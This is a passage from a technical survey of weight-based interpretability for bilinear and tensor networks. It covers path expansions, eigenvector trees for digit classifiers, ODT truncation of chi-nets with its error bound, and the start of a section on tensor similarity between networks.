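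Finding a single coefficient also takes little compute. In a three-layer network, the coefficient of a product of eight different pixels takes 2⁸ = 256 runs, one for each way of setting those pixels to 0 or 1 while every other pixel is 0. Adding the outputs, with a minus sign when an odd number of the eight pixels are 0, cancels everything except the wanted coefficient. The hard part is knowing which of the 10¹⁸ coefficients to compute.

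Elhage and colleagues found a way to measure a whole class of paths at once:

1. Run the model and store its attention patterns.
2. Run it again with these patterns, storing each head's output but adding nothing to the stream. Only the direct path contributes to the prediction.
3. Run it again, adding the outputs stored in the previous run and storing the new ones. This allows paths through one head.
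4. Repeat, allowing one more head each time.

The change in loss from one run to the next measures the effect of the longer paths that the later run includes. In a small two-layer model, paths through two heads had little effect, though they might matter more in larger models. The method also applies to bilinear stacks, where each run allows one more layer of nesting. For two layers, the third run would give x + B₁(x, x) + B₂(x, x), and the fourth would give the full output.

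Computing the whole tensor's norm, or its inner product with another network's tensor, doesn't require a list either. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compute both one layer at a time, with storage that grows with the number of layers.

### What dropping paths assumes

A natural way to shorten the list is to keep only the paths of low degree. Whether this works depends on the size of the input, as a network with a single variable shows. If each of two layers computes x + x², the output is x + 2x² + 2x³ + x⁴:

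| Input x | Terms up to degree 2 | Full output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.1221 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 21 | 156 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 |

Two terms are enough for small inputs but nearly useless for large ones. At x = −1, the output is zero only because the high-degree terms cancel the others.

The size of the layers' outputs matters in the same way. In *On residual network depth*, Dherin and Munn (2025) multiply each layer's output by a factor λ before adding it to the stream, and expand the network in powers of λ. There are at least as many terms with λ^k as there are ways to choose k of the n layers. If the terms are similar in size, the output explodes with depth, and they argue that this is why deep residual networks have needed normalisation. With λ = 1/n, they trained networks of thousands of layers without normalisation. Accuracy fell, but λ = 1/√n recovered much or all of the lost accuracy.

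In a bilinear stack, a path of degree k contains k − 1 products, because each product joins two branches into one. The path therefore has a factor of λ^(k−1), so dropping high powers of λ removes the high-degree paths. If all 1,806 paths of a four-layer network contribute equally at λ = 1, paths up to degree three supply 0.9% of the output at that value, 24% at λ = 1/√n = 1/2, and 75% at λ = 1/n = 1/4.

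Even the factor 1/n doesn't guarantee that high-degree terms are negligible. A one-variable network with layers x + x²/n approaches x + x² + x³ + … for positive x below 1 as the number of layers n grows. Every term has coefficient 1, so the low-degree terms dominate only if x is well below 1.

Some trained networks seem to rely mostly on simple terms. Dooms and colleagues rewrote a three-layer classifier for house numbers in a canonical form and found that interactions with the constant made up about 90% of the norm in the first two layers, so those layers were close to linear. But the third layer was denser, and training with added noise and strong weight decay may have favoured a simple solution.

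Dherin and Munn also cite 2016 experiments by Veit and colleagues, in which removing one layer did only moderate damage to a trained residual network but catastrophic damage to a plain one. In a four-layer bilinear stack, removing any one layer deletes 1,764 of the 1,806 paths. If such stacks were equally robust, most paths would have to contribute little or largely cancel. The 2016 experiments did not use bilinear layers, so it is only a guess that bilinear stacks would be as robust.

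Sharkey suggested training the network to satisfy the assumption that low-degree paths dominate. Each layer would add 1 to every entry of Lx, so that it computes Rx + (Lx) ⊙ (Rx), and training would penalise the size of Lx to keep the second term small. He didn't test how much this would reduce performance.

Another option is to drop the paths with the smallest norms. In *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) propose measuring a path's importance by its norm in linear residual networks, which split exactly into 2^L paths. For other networks they use truncated Taylor series, which leave a remainder that may not vanish no matter how many terms are kept. The series for a bilinear layer ends after its quadratic term, so a residual bilinear network also splits exactly, but into far more than 2^L paths.

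Paths with small norms are safe to ignore only if there are few of them. For inputs of length 1, the error from dropping a set of paths is at most the sum of their norms. If 1,000 paths each have 0.1% of the norm of the whole tensor, this bound is 100%. If their tensors were perpendicular to each other, the combined norm would be only 3.2%, but different paths need not be perpendicular. Truncating bonds in a canonical form avoids this problem. Elhage and colleagues ran their measurement because paths that look unimportant individually might matter together. Conversely, two paths with large norms may cancel.

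Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried in 2022 to interpret ordinary networks by splitting them into polynomial terms. In the discussion of *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs writes that the same approach would fail for tensor-based transformers because the number of terms grows exponentially.

### Understanding how features are built

Sharkey's note offers a different reason for hope. Researchers suspect that a network can represent many more features than it has neurons, perhaps exponentially many, although nobody had observed such numbers when he wrote. If there are that many, listing them all would be impossible. He argues that one might still understand them by learning how a layer builds them from a smaller set of primitives, just as a programmer can understand a program with an astronomical number of possible inputs by reading its code.

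A bilinear layer suits this plan because each of its outputs is a weighted sum over pairs of input features. With 100 features that are each present or absent, there are about 10³⁰ possible inputs, but 5,050 coefficients determine an output for all of them. There is one coefficient for each pair of different features and one for each feature paired with itself.

Sharkey splits the primitives into two sets. The rows of R supply "default" output features, and the rows of L supply "modifier" features, which strengthen, weaken or reverse the default ones. He proposes looking first at the default features that a given input feature modifies most. A modification has no effect if the default feature is inactive, so the input features worth studying are pairs that often occur together, where one activates a default feature and the other modifies it.

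Sharkey suggests choosing the primitives with independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose activity is as statistically independent as possible. Both this and finding out which features occur together require data, so the plan doesn't rely on weights alone. He calls this part of the note more speculative than the rest, and it contains no experiments.

The argument also covers only one layer. After two layers, the 100 input features interact up to four at a time, and each output needs 4.4 million coefficients if every term has degree four. After three layers, each output needs about 330 billion. The count stays small only if one can find a modest set of features after each layer and describe the next layer using pairs of them.

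Sharkey concedes that any choice of primitives is somewhat arbitrary, because a linear map has no preferred basis. Skip connections narrow the choice of basis a little, because every layer of a residual stack reads from and adds to the same stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can still rotate this stream without changing the model's behaviour, as long as one also rotates every matrix that reads from or writes to it.

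## Tracing features back through layers by repeated eigendecomposition (2024)

Sharkey's note left open how to find a modest set of features after each layer without using data. In a June 2024 workshop paper on weight-based decomposition, Pearce and colleagues proposed a method that uses only the weights, starting at the output and working backwards one layer at a time.

### The step for one layer

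Pick an output direction u, such as the one that gives the score for the digit 6, and form its symmetrised interaction matrix Q. If Q has eigenvalues λ_i and perpendicular eigenvectors v_i of length 1, the output along u is

x^T Q x = Σ_i λ_i (v_i·x)².

Each term contains only one eigenvector, so the eigenvectors' contributions add. An eigenvector interpreted as an input pattern that drives a chosen output is called an eigenfeature. Its sign is arbitrary because its dot product with the input is squared.

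For a one-layer classifier of handwritten digits, Pearce and colleagues kept only the ten eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues for each digit and lost less than 1% of the accuracy. Many of the top eigenvectors look like a whole digit or part of one. Networks of the same size trained from different starting weights had similar top eigenvectors, with cosine similarities of around 0.9 for the first five or so. But a single eigenvector can be misleading. For the digit 1, the three images that most strongly activate the largest positive eigenvector are all 4s. The largest negative eigenvector responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, and probably cancels the response to 4s.

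### Repeating the step

In a two-layer network, the second layer's input is the first layer's output h, so its eigenvectors v_i are directions in the space of h. Each v_i can therefore serve as an output direction for the first layer. It gives a new interaction matrix, with eigenvalues λ_ij and eigenvectors v_ij, and

v_i·h = Σ_j λ_ij (v_ij·x)².

Substituting this into the formula for the second layer gives

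y = Σ_i λ_i (Σ_j λ_ij (v_ij·x)²)².

Each extra layer requires one more round of eigendecomposition and adds one more nested square to the formula. The result is a tree with the output at the root and first-layer eigenvectors at the leaves. The formula is exact as long as no branches are dropped.

Eigenvectors within a layer don't interact, but squaring the inner sum brings interactions back. Branch i contains the term 2λ_i λ_ij λ_ik (v_ij·x)² (v_ik·x)² for every pair of its leaves j and k. In a two-layer tree, contributions from leaves on different branches are only added together. In a deeper tree, two leaves interact only in the layer where their branches join.

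The earlier example, y = h₁h₂ with h₁ = x₁x₂ and h₂ = x₁² − x₂², gives this tree, with eigenvalues on the branches:

```
                          y
                 /                 \
               0.5                −0.5
               /                     \
       (h₁ + h₂)/√2             (h₁ − h₂)/√2
        /        \               /        \
     0.79       −0.79         0.79       −0.79
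      /            \           /            \
(0.97, 0.23)  (0.23, −0.97) (0.23, 0.97)  (0.97, −0.23)
```

For the input (2, 1), the two branches contribute 6.25 and −0.25, which sum to the correct output of 6. The first layer computes the linear functions x₁, x₂, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, but none of these appears among the leaves.

### Two layers on handwritten digits

Pearce and colleagues applied the procedure to a two-layer digit classifier of width 300, without biases or normalisation. For each digit, the second layer typically had one prominent positive eigenvalue and one prominent negative one. Call their eigenvectors P and N. Tracing both back to the first layer gave four groups of image patterns. For the digit 6, these were:

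| Second-layer eigenvector | Leaves with positive eigenvalues | Leaves with negative eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| P (raises the score for 6) | sharp lines specific to 6 | vague shapes unlike a 6 |
| N (lowers the score for 6) | sharp lines unlike a 6 | vague shapes like a 6 |

The other digits showed a similar pattern. The researchers hypothesize that this pattern helps the network tell real 6s from lookalikes. A lookalike matches the vague 6 shapes in N, which lowers its score, but doesn't match the sharp lines in P. A real 6 matches both, and its match with the sharp lines is strong enough to outweigh its match with the vague shapes.

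The squares complicate this account because an image that strongly matches the vague shapes unlike a 6 also raises the score for 6. P·h is the match with the sharp 6 lines minus the match with those vague shapes, so such an image makes P·h very negative and its square large. Something else has to cancel this increase, perhaps the sharp lines in N.

The two branches can also be read as a single product. If their eigenvalues are λ and −λ, together they contribute

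λ(P·h)² − λ(N·h)² = λ ((P − N)·h) ((P + N)·h).

According to the table, P − N adds the patterns that resemble a 6 and subtracts those that don't, while P + N adds the sharp patterns and subtracts the vague ones. The score would then be roughly "resembles a 6" times "sharp". A vague 6 would also score low, because its resemblance is positive and its sharpness negative. This reading holds only if the two eigenvalues are similar in size and the patterns in P and N have similar strengths, which the pictures alone can't show.

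Pearce and colleagues reported no causal test of their hypothesis, such as setting N's eigenvalue to zero and checking whether the network then mistakes more lookalikes for 6s. They also didn't report how accurate the two-layer network remains when only its largest branches are kept, although they did for one layer. The images may be clean partly because they trained the networks with weight decay and added noise to the input of every layer. In an experiment without either, the eigenvectors were noisier and had large values at the edges of the image, where digits rarely have ink.

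### Ninety thousand leaves

A tree for L layers of width d has d^L leaves per output. The two-layer classifier has width 300, so each digit's tree has 300² = 90,000 leaves. Each leaf is a vector of 300 numbers, so one tree contains 27 million numbers, although the two layers have at most 540,000 weights. A third layer would raise the number of leaves to 27 million, and a fourth to 8.1 billion.

Much of the tree is redundant. Quadratic functions of 300 variables form a space of only 45,150 dimensions, so the 90,000 squares at the leaves can't all be linearly independent. The tree repeats the first layer once for every second-layer eigenvector and describes each copy in a different basis.

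Pearce and colleagues thought the tree could help researchers study how small networks build features, but was unlikely to be useful for very large models or realistic ones with attention. A month later, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) wrote on their project page, *Bilinear Decomposition*, that the approach was feasible only for shallow models and that they were looking for ways to reduce the number of eigenvectors.

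### Why large eigenvalues can mislead

Pruning the tree to the two largest eigenvalues at each branching would leave only eight leaves in a three-layer tree, but it could keep directions that the previous layer hardly produces. An eigenvalue measures only how strongly one layer responds to a direction.

Suppose the second layer computes

y = 100h₁² + h₂²,

while the first layer computes h₁ = x₁x₂/100 and h₂ = x₁² − x₂². The second layer's eigenvalues are 100 and 1, so pruning by eigenvalue would keep h₁. For the input (2, 1), however, h₁ is 0.02 and h₂ is 3. The h₁ branch contributes 0.04 and the h₂ branch contributes 9.

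A better measure is the norm of the branch's tensor, which is |λ_i| times the sum of the squared eigenvalues one layer down, Σ_j λ_ij². In this example, the norm is 0.005 for h₁ and 2 for h₂. But two branches with large norms and opposite signs may mostly cancel, as P and N might in the digit classifier. In 2025, Dooms and colleagues addressed this by ranking directions by their effect on the whole tensor.

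The problem gets worse with depth. If the first layer's output along some direction is ten times smaller, that direction's contribution is 100 times smaller after one more layer and 10,000 times smaller after two. Eigenvalues near the output don't include these factors.

The eigenvectors also depend on how the network scales its hidden values. In the tree above, doubling h₁ and halving the weight that the second layer gives it doesn't change the function, but the two branches become proportional to 2h₁ + h₂ and 2h₁ − h₂, and the leaf (0.97, 0.23) becomes (0.92, 0.38). Rotating the hidden values would have left the leaves unchanged. Only the numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues in the second layer stay the same under every change of gauge. The product reading is more stable when the second layer's matrix has exactly two nonzero eigenvalues, one of each sign, because the function y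 = h₁h₂ has the same two factors, up to scale, in either version of the network.

Training may prevent large eigenvalues on directions that the previous layer hardly produces. Pearce and colleagues added noise to each layer's input, with about a third of that input's standard deviation, and such eigenvalues would mostly amplify this noise. In their one-layer models, the eigenvector with the highest average activation on real images often had the largest or second-largest eigenvalue. They did not make this comparison for two layers.

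### Output directions from sparse autoencoders

In their longer paper, presented at ICLR in 2025, Pearce and colleagues mention later layers as a possible source of output directions, but they analyse only one bilinear layer at a time in their experiments. One of their language models has six layers of width 512. Even ignoring attention, the full tree for one output would have 512⁶ leaves, or about 18 quadrillion.

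They trained sparse autoencoders on the inputs and outputs of this model's bilinear layers. A feature found in a layer's output gives the direction u, and the eigenvectors show which combinations of the layer's inputs drive that feature. The analysis stops there and starts again from new features at the next layer examined.

Their main example, which they say they picked by hand, is a fourth-layer feature that activates on words such as "not" and "never" and helps reverse the sentiment of the next word. It needs sentiment and negation features as input at the same time. Its interaction matrix has two eigenvalues much larger in magnitude than the rest, 0.62 and −0.66, which is the pattern a product of two linear functions gives. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. When a negation feature is also present, the positive eigenvector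 responds much more strongly. An approximation from these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active.

They then tested many features in one layer of this model and of two larger ones, with 12 and 16 layers. The chosen layer was about two thirds of the way through each model. On inputs where a feature was active, a single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and two were enough to exceed 0.75 for most features. This supports the claim that large activations often come from a few directions better than a hand-picked example does, but it doesn't show how the earlier layers produced those directions.

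The results also depended on how long the sparse autoencoders had trained. Pearce and colleagues trained five on the same layer of the largest model, each for twice as long as the one before. Between the shortest and longest runs, the average correlation with two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The layer's weights did not change, so whether it looked simple depended heavily on the choice of output directions. Because the autoencoder learns these directions from data, it may provide none for a mechanism that responds only to inputs missing from its training data.

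The same paper describes an alternative for when no output directions are available. The method unfolds the layer's tensor into a matrix with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs, then takes its singular value decomposition. In a one-layer digit classifier, the strongest direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal one, mainly 5. The method needs no data, but in a deep network it would again rank directions by the weights of a single layer.

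### Directions from probes

In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) obtained output directions from probes, which are linear classifiers trained to detect a concept in a network's activations. Their network controlled a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. It used bilinear convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. They trained probes to detect cheese at one position, using 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 without, and then decomposed the layer before the probe.

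They also tested the network by removing parts of it, which the two-layer digit study had not done. Each output channel in the convolutional layers computes one product of two linear functions, so its interaction matrix has at most two nonzero eigenvalues. Keeping only the two largest eigenvectors for each channel, across all these layers, therefore removed nothing, and the agent performed as well as before. When they kept only one eigenvector per channel, the agent still solved mazes but took more steps.

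A test on the final fully connected layer is more informative. Each action had many eigenvalues of significant size, yet keeping only one eigenvector per action preserved a success rate of nearly 100%. This is good evidence that a few directions can be enough for a task, but the test covered only one layer, not a chain of eigenvectors traced back through several.

### Perpendicular directions and mixed meanings

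Eigenvectors of the same interaction matrix are perpendicular even when the patterns a network uses are not. Suppose an output responds to two overlapping strokes, a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), so that it equals (a·x)² + (b·x)². The eigenvectors are (0.89, 0.45), with eigenvalue 1.6, and (0.45, −0.89), with eigenvalue 0.4. The first is proportional to a + b and the second to a − b, so neither matches either stroke. Harshman raised this objection to perpendicular factors in psychology.

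In 2024, Pearce and colleagues warned that a feature might be split among several eigenvectors, or that an eigenvector might make sense only together with others. In their ICLR paper, they expected this problem to be worst for outputs with many large eigenvalues. In a full tree, only leaves from the same branching have to be perpendicular, so the same stroke could also appear in slightly different forms in many branches.

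A single eigenvector can also have several meanings. Because its activation is a square, an image can activate it by matching either the positive or the negative part of its pattern. One eigenvector for the digit 1 therefore responds to 1s that slant in different directions. Pearce and colleagues expect that if each digit filled only one quarter of the image, eigenvectors would combine unrelated patterns from all four quarters, because these patterns would never appear together. Language is similarly sparse, because a text uses only a few of the possible words. In a one-layer language model, the top eigenvector for predicting "swim" responded both to "love to", which can precede many verbs, and to sentences about putting on clothes, where "swim" begins "swimsuit".

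The ICLR paper suggests applying sparse dictionary learning directly to a layer's tensor, so directions would no longer have to be perpendicular. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) takes a related approach to a network's activations. It describes them with quadratic functions and combines these functions into low-dimensional curved shapes, so a feature no longer has to be a single direction.

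## Diagonalising and truncating a whole stack of layers (2025)

Repeated eigendecomposition gives every output its own tree with d^L leaves, and it ranks the directions in a hidden layer using only the next layer's weights. In April 2025, Dooms and colleagues published ODT (orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation), a method that avoids both problems. It finds one set of directions for each layer, shared by all the outputs, and ranks them by how much of the whole network's tensor depends on them. ODT applies to χ-nets, short for "compositionally and hierarchically interpretable" networks. It adapts the hierarchical truncation of the 2000s to a tree in which many tensors are copies of each other.

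### Copying as the only nonlinear step

A χ-net starts with a linear embedding, which turns the input and a constant 1 into a hidden vector. This vector passes through L bilinear layers, and a linear unembedding then produces the scores. After training, Dooms and colleagues symmetrise each layer.

In their diagrams, a cloning operator sits in front of each layer and turns a vector x into x ⊗ x. The rest of the layer is then a linear map on such pairs. The idea comes from the no-cloning theorem of quantum physics, which says that no linear map can copy every vector. A linear map that copied both x and y would have to send x + y to x ⊗ x + y ⊗ y, but a true copy is

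(x + y) ⊗ (x + y) = x ⊗ x + x ⊗ y + y ⊗ x + y ⊗ y.

The two middle terms are the interactions between x and y, which a linear network can't compute.

Moving all the copying down to the input unfolds the network into its tree. With three layers, the tree has eight copies of the embedding, four of the first layer, two of the second and one of the third. Each copy has one bond leading up from it, so there are 15 bonds. With L layers, there are 2^(L+1) − 1.

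### The algorithm

The first pass makes the tensors orthogonal with the usual sweep for trees, from the input to the output. Starting with the embedding, it flattens each tensor into a matrix with one row per output and factors the matrix as RQ, a QR decomposition with rows and columns exchanged. It keeps Q as the new tensor and multiplies R into both inputs of the next layer. It multiplies the last R into the unembedding.

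The second pass goes back from the output to the input and finds the important directions:

1. Multiply the transpose of the unembedding by the unembedding. This gives the Gram matrix of the top bond.
2. Compute the Gram matrix of each lower bond from the one above it, as in the diagram below.
3. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of every Gram matrix. The eigenvalues are the squared singular values of the whole tensor at that bond.

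```
        ┌──[ G above ]──┐
        |               |
      [ Q ]           [ Q ]
      /   \           /   \
     j     └─── k ───┘     j'
```

In symbols, step 2 computes

G_jj' = Σ_aa'k G⁺_aa' Q_ajk Q_a'j'k,

where G⁺ is the Gram matrix above. The wire labelled k stands for a whole branch of the tree contracted with its own copy. That branch is orthogonal after the first pass, so it reduces to a plain wire.

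Truncation then keeps only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues at each bond and multiplies them into the tensors on either side.

One Gram matrix per layer is enough because swapping the two inputs of a symmetrised layer leaves the tree unchanged. These swaps can move any copy of a bond to the place of any other, so all copies have the same Gram matrix. The tree of a ten-layer network has 2,047 bonds but needs only 11 eigendecompositions.

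If the singular values at a bond are all different, this procedure also fixes the gauge there, apart from signs. Two networks that differ only by a change of gauge then end up with the same directions.

### A small example

Let the first layer compute h₁ = 10x₁² and h₂ = x₂², and let the second compute

y = 0.11h₁² + 1.8h₁h₂ + 11h₂² = 11x₁⁴ + 18x₁²x₂² + 11x₂⁴.

In the second layer's weights, h₂ looks a hundred times as important as h₁, although y treats x₁ and x₂ alike.

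Flattened into a matrix, the first layer has the rows (10, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). They are already perpendicular, so R is diagonal with entries 10 and 1, and the new hidden values are x₁² and x₂². Multiplying R into both inputs of the second layer gives

```
| 10  0 |  | 0.11  0.9 |  | 10  0 |     | 11   9 |
|  0  1 |  | 0.9    11 |  |  0  1 |  =  |  9  11 |
```

There is only one output, so the remainder can stay in this layer. The Gram matrix of the middle bond is the square of the matrix on the right, with rows (202, 198) and (198, 202). Its eigenvalues are 400 and 4, with eigenvectors proportional to (1, 1) and (1, −1). The singular values are therefore 20 and 2, and in the new directions the function is

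y = 10(x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₁² − x₂²)².

Dropping the second term causes an error of 2 in a tensor of norm 20.1, or about 10%. Keeping only the top eigenvector of the original second layer would cause an error of 3.6, and the outputs differ too:

| Input | Exact output | One direction from ODT | Top eigenvector of the second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 11 | 10 | 7.4 |
| (0, 1) | 11 | 10 | 11.0 |
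| (1, 1) | 40 | 40 | 36.5 |

At the next bond down, step 2 gives a Gram matrix of 202 times the identity, so the two inputs are equally important and neither can be truncated.

### Cost

For L layers of hidden width h, the running time grows as Lh⁴, which is only linear in depth. The h⁴ arises because each layer requires decomposing and multiplying matrices with h rows and h² columns. Memory grows as h³, the size of one layer's full tensor, and Dooms and colleagues expect it to become the bottleneck for wide models. At four bytes per number, a layer's tensor takes about 67 megabytes at their width of 256 and would take 275 gigabytes at a width of 4,096.

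### The error bound and a slip in its notation

The bound lets a user choose a relative error ε in advance. If the squared singular values dropped at each bond make up at most ε²/(2^(L+1) − 1) of the total there, then

‖T − T'‖ ≤ ε‖T‖.

For three layers and an error of 1%, each bond may lose about 0.26% of the norm.

As with chains, the squared error is at most the sum of the squared errors from truncating each of the 15 bonds alone. *Tree tensor network states represent low-energy states faithfully* (2025) proves this for trees, even when the order of the truncations matters. The count of 15 agrees with the older factor of √(2d − 3) for trees, since eight inputs and one output make d = 9. The truncated network's error is therefore at most √15, or about 3.9, times that of the best tree with the same bond dimensions.

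The χ-net paper's formula is slightly different because it compares the squared Frobenius norms of the Gram matrices before and after truncation, which are sums of the fourth powers of the singular values. Dooms and colleagues cite *Learning with tree-based tensor formats* (Grelier, Nouy and Chevreuil, 2018) for the proof, but that paper uses the squares, whose sum is the trace of the Gram matrix. With squares, dropping the weaker direction in the small example removes 4 of 404, or 1%, which correctly corresponds to an error of 10%. The printed formula gives 16 of 160,016, or 0.01%, which would correspond to an error of 1%.

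A long tail of small singular values makes the discrepancy worse. If one squared singular value is 1 and a hundred others are 0.01, dropping the hundred small ones removes half of the squared norm, but the printed formula gives 1%. The formula is probably a slip in notation, since the paper also refers to the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix as singular values. The error doesn't affect the order of the directions, but the trace is the right quantity to use when setting a tolerance.

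### What the tensor norm leaves out

Even the corrected bound applies to the error in the tree's coefficients, and a small error there does not guarantee a small error in the outputs. In the models of Grelier and colleagues, every leaf has its own independent variable and a set of functions orthonormal under that variable's distribution, so the norm of the tensor equals the root mean square of the output. A χ-net sends the same input to every leaf, so this equality no longer holds.

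Even a single layer with 256 inputs shows the difference. The sum of all 256 squares has the same tensor norm, 16, as the sum of 128 of them minus the sum of the other 128. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the mean squared output is 66,048 for the first function and 512 for the second. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues later derived a correction for inputs of this kind, but ODT uses the uncorrected norm.

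With two layers, the tree can contain structure that has no effect on the output. Let h₁ = x₁², h₂ = x₁x₂ and h₃ = x₂², and let the second layer compute h₁h₃ − h₂². The result is zero for every input, but the tree's tensor is not zero, and ODT finds three directions at the middle bond, each with a singular value of ½. Symmetrising each layer separately can't remove this redundancy, because it comes from exchanging inputs between branches.

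The bound limits the error for any particular input only very loosely. For three layers, the output error is at most the tensor error times the eighth power of the input's length. A 32 × 32 greyscale image with typical pixel values of ½ has a length of about 16, so this factor is more than four billion. Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the loss to future work.

There is also evidence that the share of the norm preserved can be a poor guide to behaviour. In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, Xu (2026) trained small ordinary transformers on arithmetic modulo 97 and truncated the change that training had made to each weight matrix. Keeping the 50 strongest directions preserved about 88% of the squared norm, but accuracy was no better than guessing and recovered only with 80 to 100 directions. Xu studied different networks and truncated each matrix separately, which ODT is designed to avoid.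 The result still shows that the accuracy of a truncated network needs testing on data.

### Three layers on house numbers

Dooms and colleagues carried out this test on SVHN, a collection of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. They converted the images to grey, added noise during training, and used a hidden width of 256. They also trained ReLU networks of the same depths for comparison:

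| Layers | χ-net accuracy | ReLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

The χ-nets are 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than the ReLU networks at every depth, although the paper's abstract describes the accuracy as equal. A single ReLU layer does slightly better than three bilinear layers. The ReLU networks also kept improving with more passes through the data, while the χ-nets sometimes did not.

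They then truncated the three-layer χ-net. Removing about 70% of its bond dimensions had no effect on accuracy, and removing about 90% caused a small drop. Oddly, the loss dipped at around 90%. Dooms and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the network may have a core that generalises well and a long tail of spurious correlations. Removing part of the tail might then upset a balance, while removing all of it would help.

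Some of the 70% could be removed from any network of this shape. The unembedding has only ten outputs, so the bond just before it has rank at most 10. At least 246 of that bond's 256 dimensions are therefore unused, which is about 24% of all the dimensions at the four bonds. The rest of the reduction is still substantial and depends on what the network learned.

The comparison between ODT and decomposing each layer separately uses effective dimension, a weighted count of directions. It equals n if n directions are equally strong and the rest have zero strength, and it is close to 1 if one direction dominates.

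| Bond | Each layer separately | ODT |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding to first layer | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| First to second layer | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| Second to third layer | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| Third layer to unembedding | 229.2 | 5.7 |

The difference in the last row is partly trivial, because an analysis of the third layer alone can't account for the unembedding discarding most of that layer's output. It's unclear whether the ODT column uses singular values or their squares. Squaring would make the strongest directions dominate more and lower the effective dimension. The accuracies after truncation don't depend on this choice.

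### Patterns in the pixels

In the truncated form, each row of the embedding is an image, which Dooms and colleagues call an atom. Some atoms look like rough digits, and others detect edges in one part of the input. The first two layers mostly add up atoms, because about 90% of their norm lies in interactions with the constant.

This near-linearity makes it easy to trace a direction back to the pixels. For each digit, Dooms and colleagues took the eigenvectors of the third layer's interaction matrix and followed them back through the constant terms of the earlier layers. This path doesn't branch, so each eigenvector gives one image instead of a tree of them. The strongest positive eigenvector usually looks like a typical example of the digit, and the second like its most prominent stroke. Negative eigenvectors tend to show strokes that would turn the digit into a different one. For example,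 one such stroke would close the top of a 5 and make it look like a 9.

They also used these patterns to explain the prediction for a single 3 that looked almost like a 9. The pattern with the largest positive contribution supported 9, but many smaller negative contributions lowered the score for 9 to just below the score for 3. An explanation based only on the strongest pattern would therefore have pointed to the wrong digit.

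### How much of this involves several layers

The experiment is good evidence that ODT can find simple structure missed by looking at each layer separately. Three bilinear layers can compute a polynomial of degree eight, and the decomposition indicates, without using any images, that this network makes little use of the high-degree terms. The experiment is much weaker evidence that ODT can explain a mechanism that needs several layers, because this network may not have one.

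The accuracies support the same conclusion. A linear model gets 23%, one bilinear layer gets 83.8%, and two more layers add only 1.6 points. If the first two layers mostly pass on sums of atoms, the network is close to a one-layer model with a longer embedding, and its digit patterns are much like those Pearce and colleagues had already found in one-layer networks. One could test this directly by deleting every interaction in the first two layers that doesn't involve the constant and measuring the accuracy. If it stayed near 85.4%, the network would be quadratic for practical purposes, whereas a fall to 83.8% would mean the deleted terms account for the whole benefit of depth. Dooms and colleagues report no such test.

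The low effective dimensions in the first two rows are also weaker evidence than they seem that few directions matter. In a purely linear function passed through three layers, every term has the signal in one of the eight copies of the input and the constant in the other seven. The constant therefore accounts for at least ⅞ of the squared norm at the input bond, however many directions the function uses. Without the constant, the effective dimension was about 14 at every bond, which is a better estimate of how many directions matter. Dooms and colleagues think it reflects the number of dimensions in which the images vary.

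Another problem is that the constant's share of the norm depends on the units of the input. If pixel values ran from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the same function would have linear coefficients 255 times smaller and quadratic coefficients 65,025 times smaller. The constant's share would rise, and the network would look more linear even though it gave the same answers for the same pictures. The 90% figure supports near-linearity only if the values multiplied by these weights are not much larger than the constant, which is impossible to tell from the weights alone.

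### Deeper and larger models

Dooms and colleagues warn that deeper models may contain complex interactions across layers that are harder to interpret. Researchers building on their work have not yet tested ODT on such models. Dooms and colleagues announced on their project website, CompInterp (2025), that they were extending their methods to convolutional networks and transformers. In 2026, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues reused the recursion for Gram matrices to compare networks, but they reported no truncation. The largest network they compared was a two-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters and no MLP layers. Riggs did not apply ODT to the much larger transformers in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*.

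A reply in the online discussion of the paper by Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues points out another problem. ODT leaves fewer directions in each layer but still connects almost every direction to almost every direction in the next, which makes later features hard to describe in terms of earlier ones. Rotating the directions to make the connections sparser would help somewhat, but the directions would still have to be perpendicular. The interaction matrices in the house-number network were sparse in the first two layers, where the constant dominated, and denser in the third, so the problem may well be worse in networks that use more of their depth.

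Including data in the decomposition might solve some of the other problems. The tutorial on the CompInterp website suggests treating a set of inputs as an extra linear layer at the bottom of the network, so that ODT would run from samples to outputs. This would remove the dependence on pixel units. However, in a three-layer tree the norm would sum over every choice of eight images, one for each copy of the input, whereas a real prediction uses the same image for all eight copies. The decomposition would therefore still give weight to combinations that the network never computes.

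In their later theoretical paper *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues define an explanation's faithfulness relative to a distribution of data. They no longer treat accuracy on all inputs as the only standard, so a researcher can require a close match on inputs that matter for a task and accept larger errors elsewhere.

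## Comparing networks through their tensors (2026)

Checking whether a simplified network is faithful to the original means comparing two networks, and researchers usually do this by running both on test data. In May 2026, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues proposed comparing the weights instead. Their measure, tensor similarity, is the cosine of the angle between the two networks' full tensors:

sim(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

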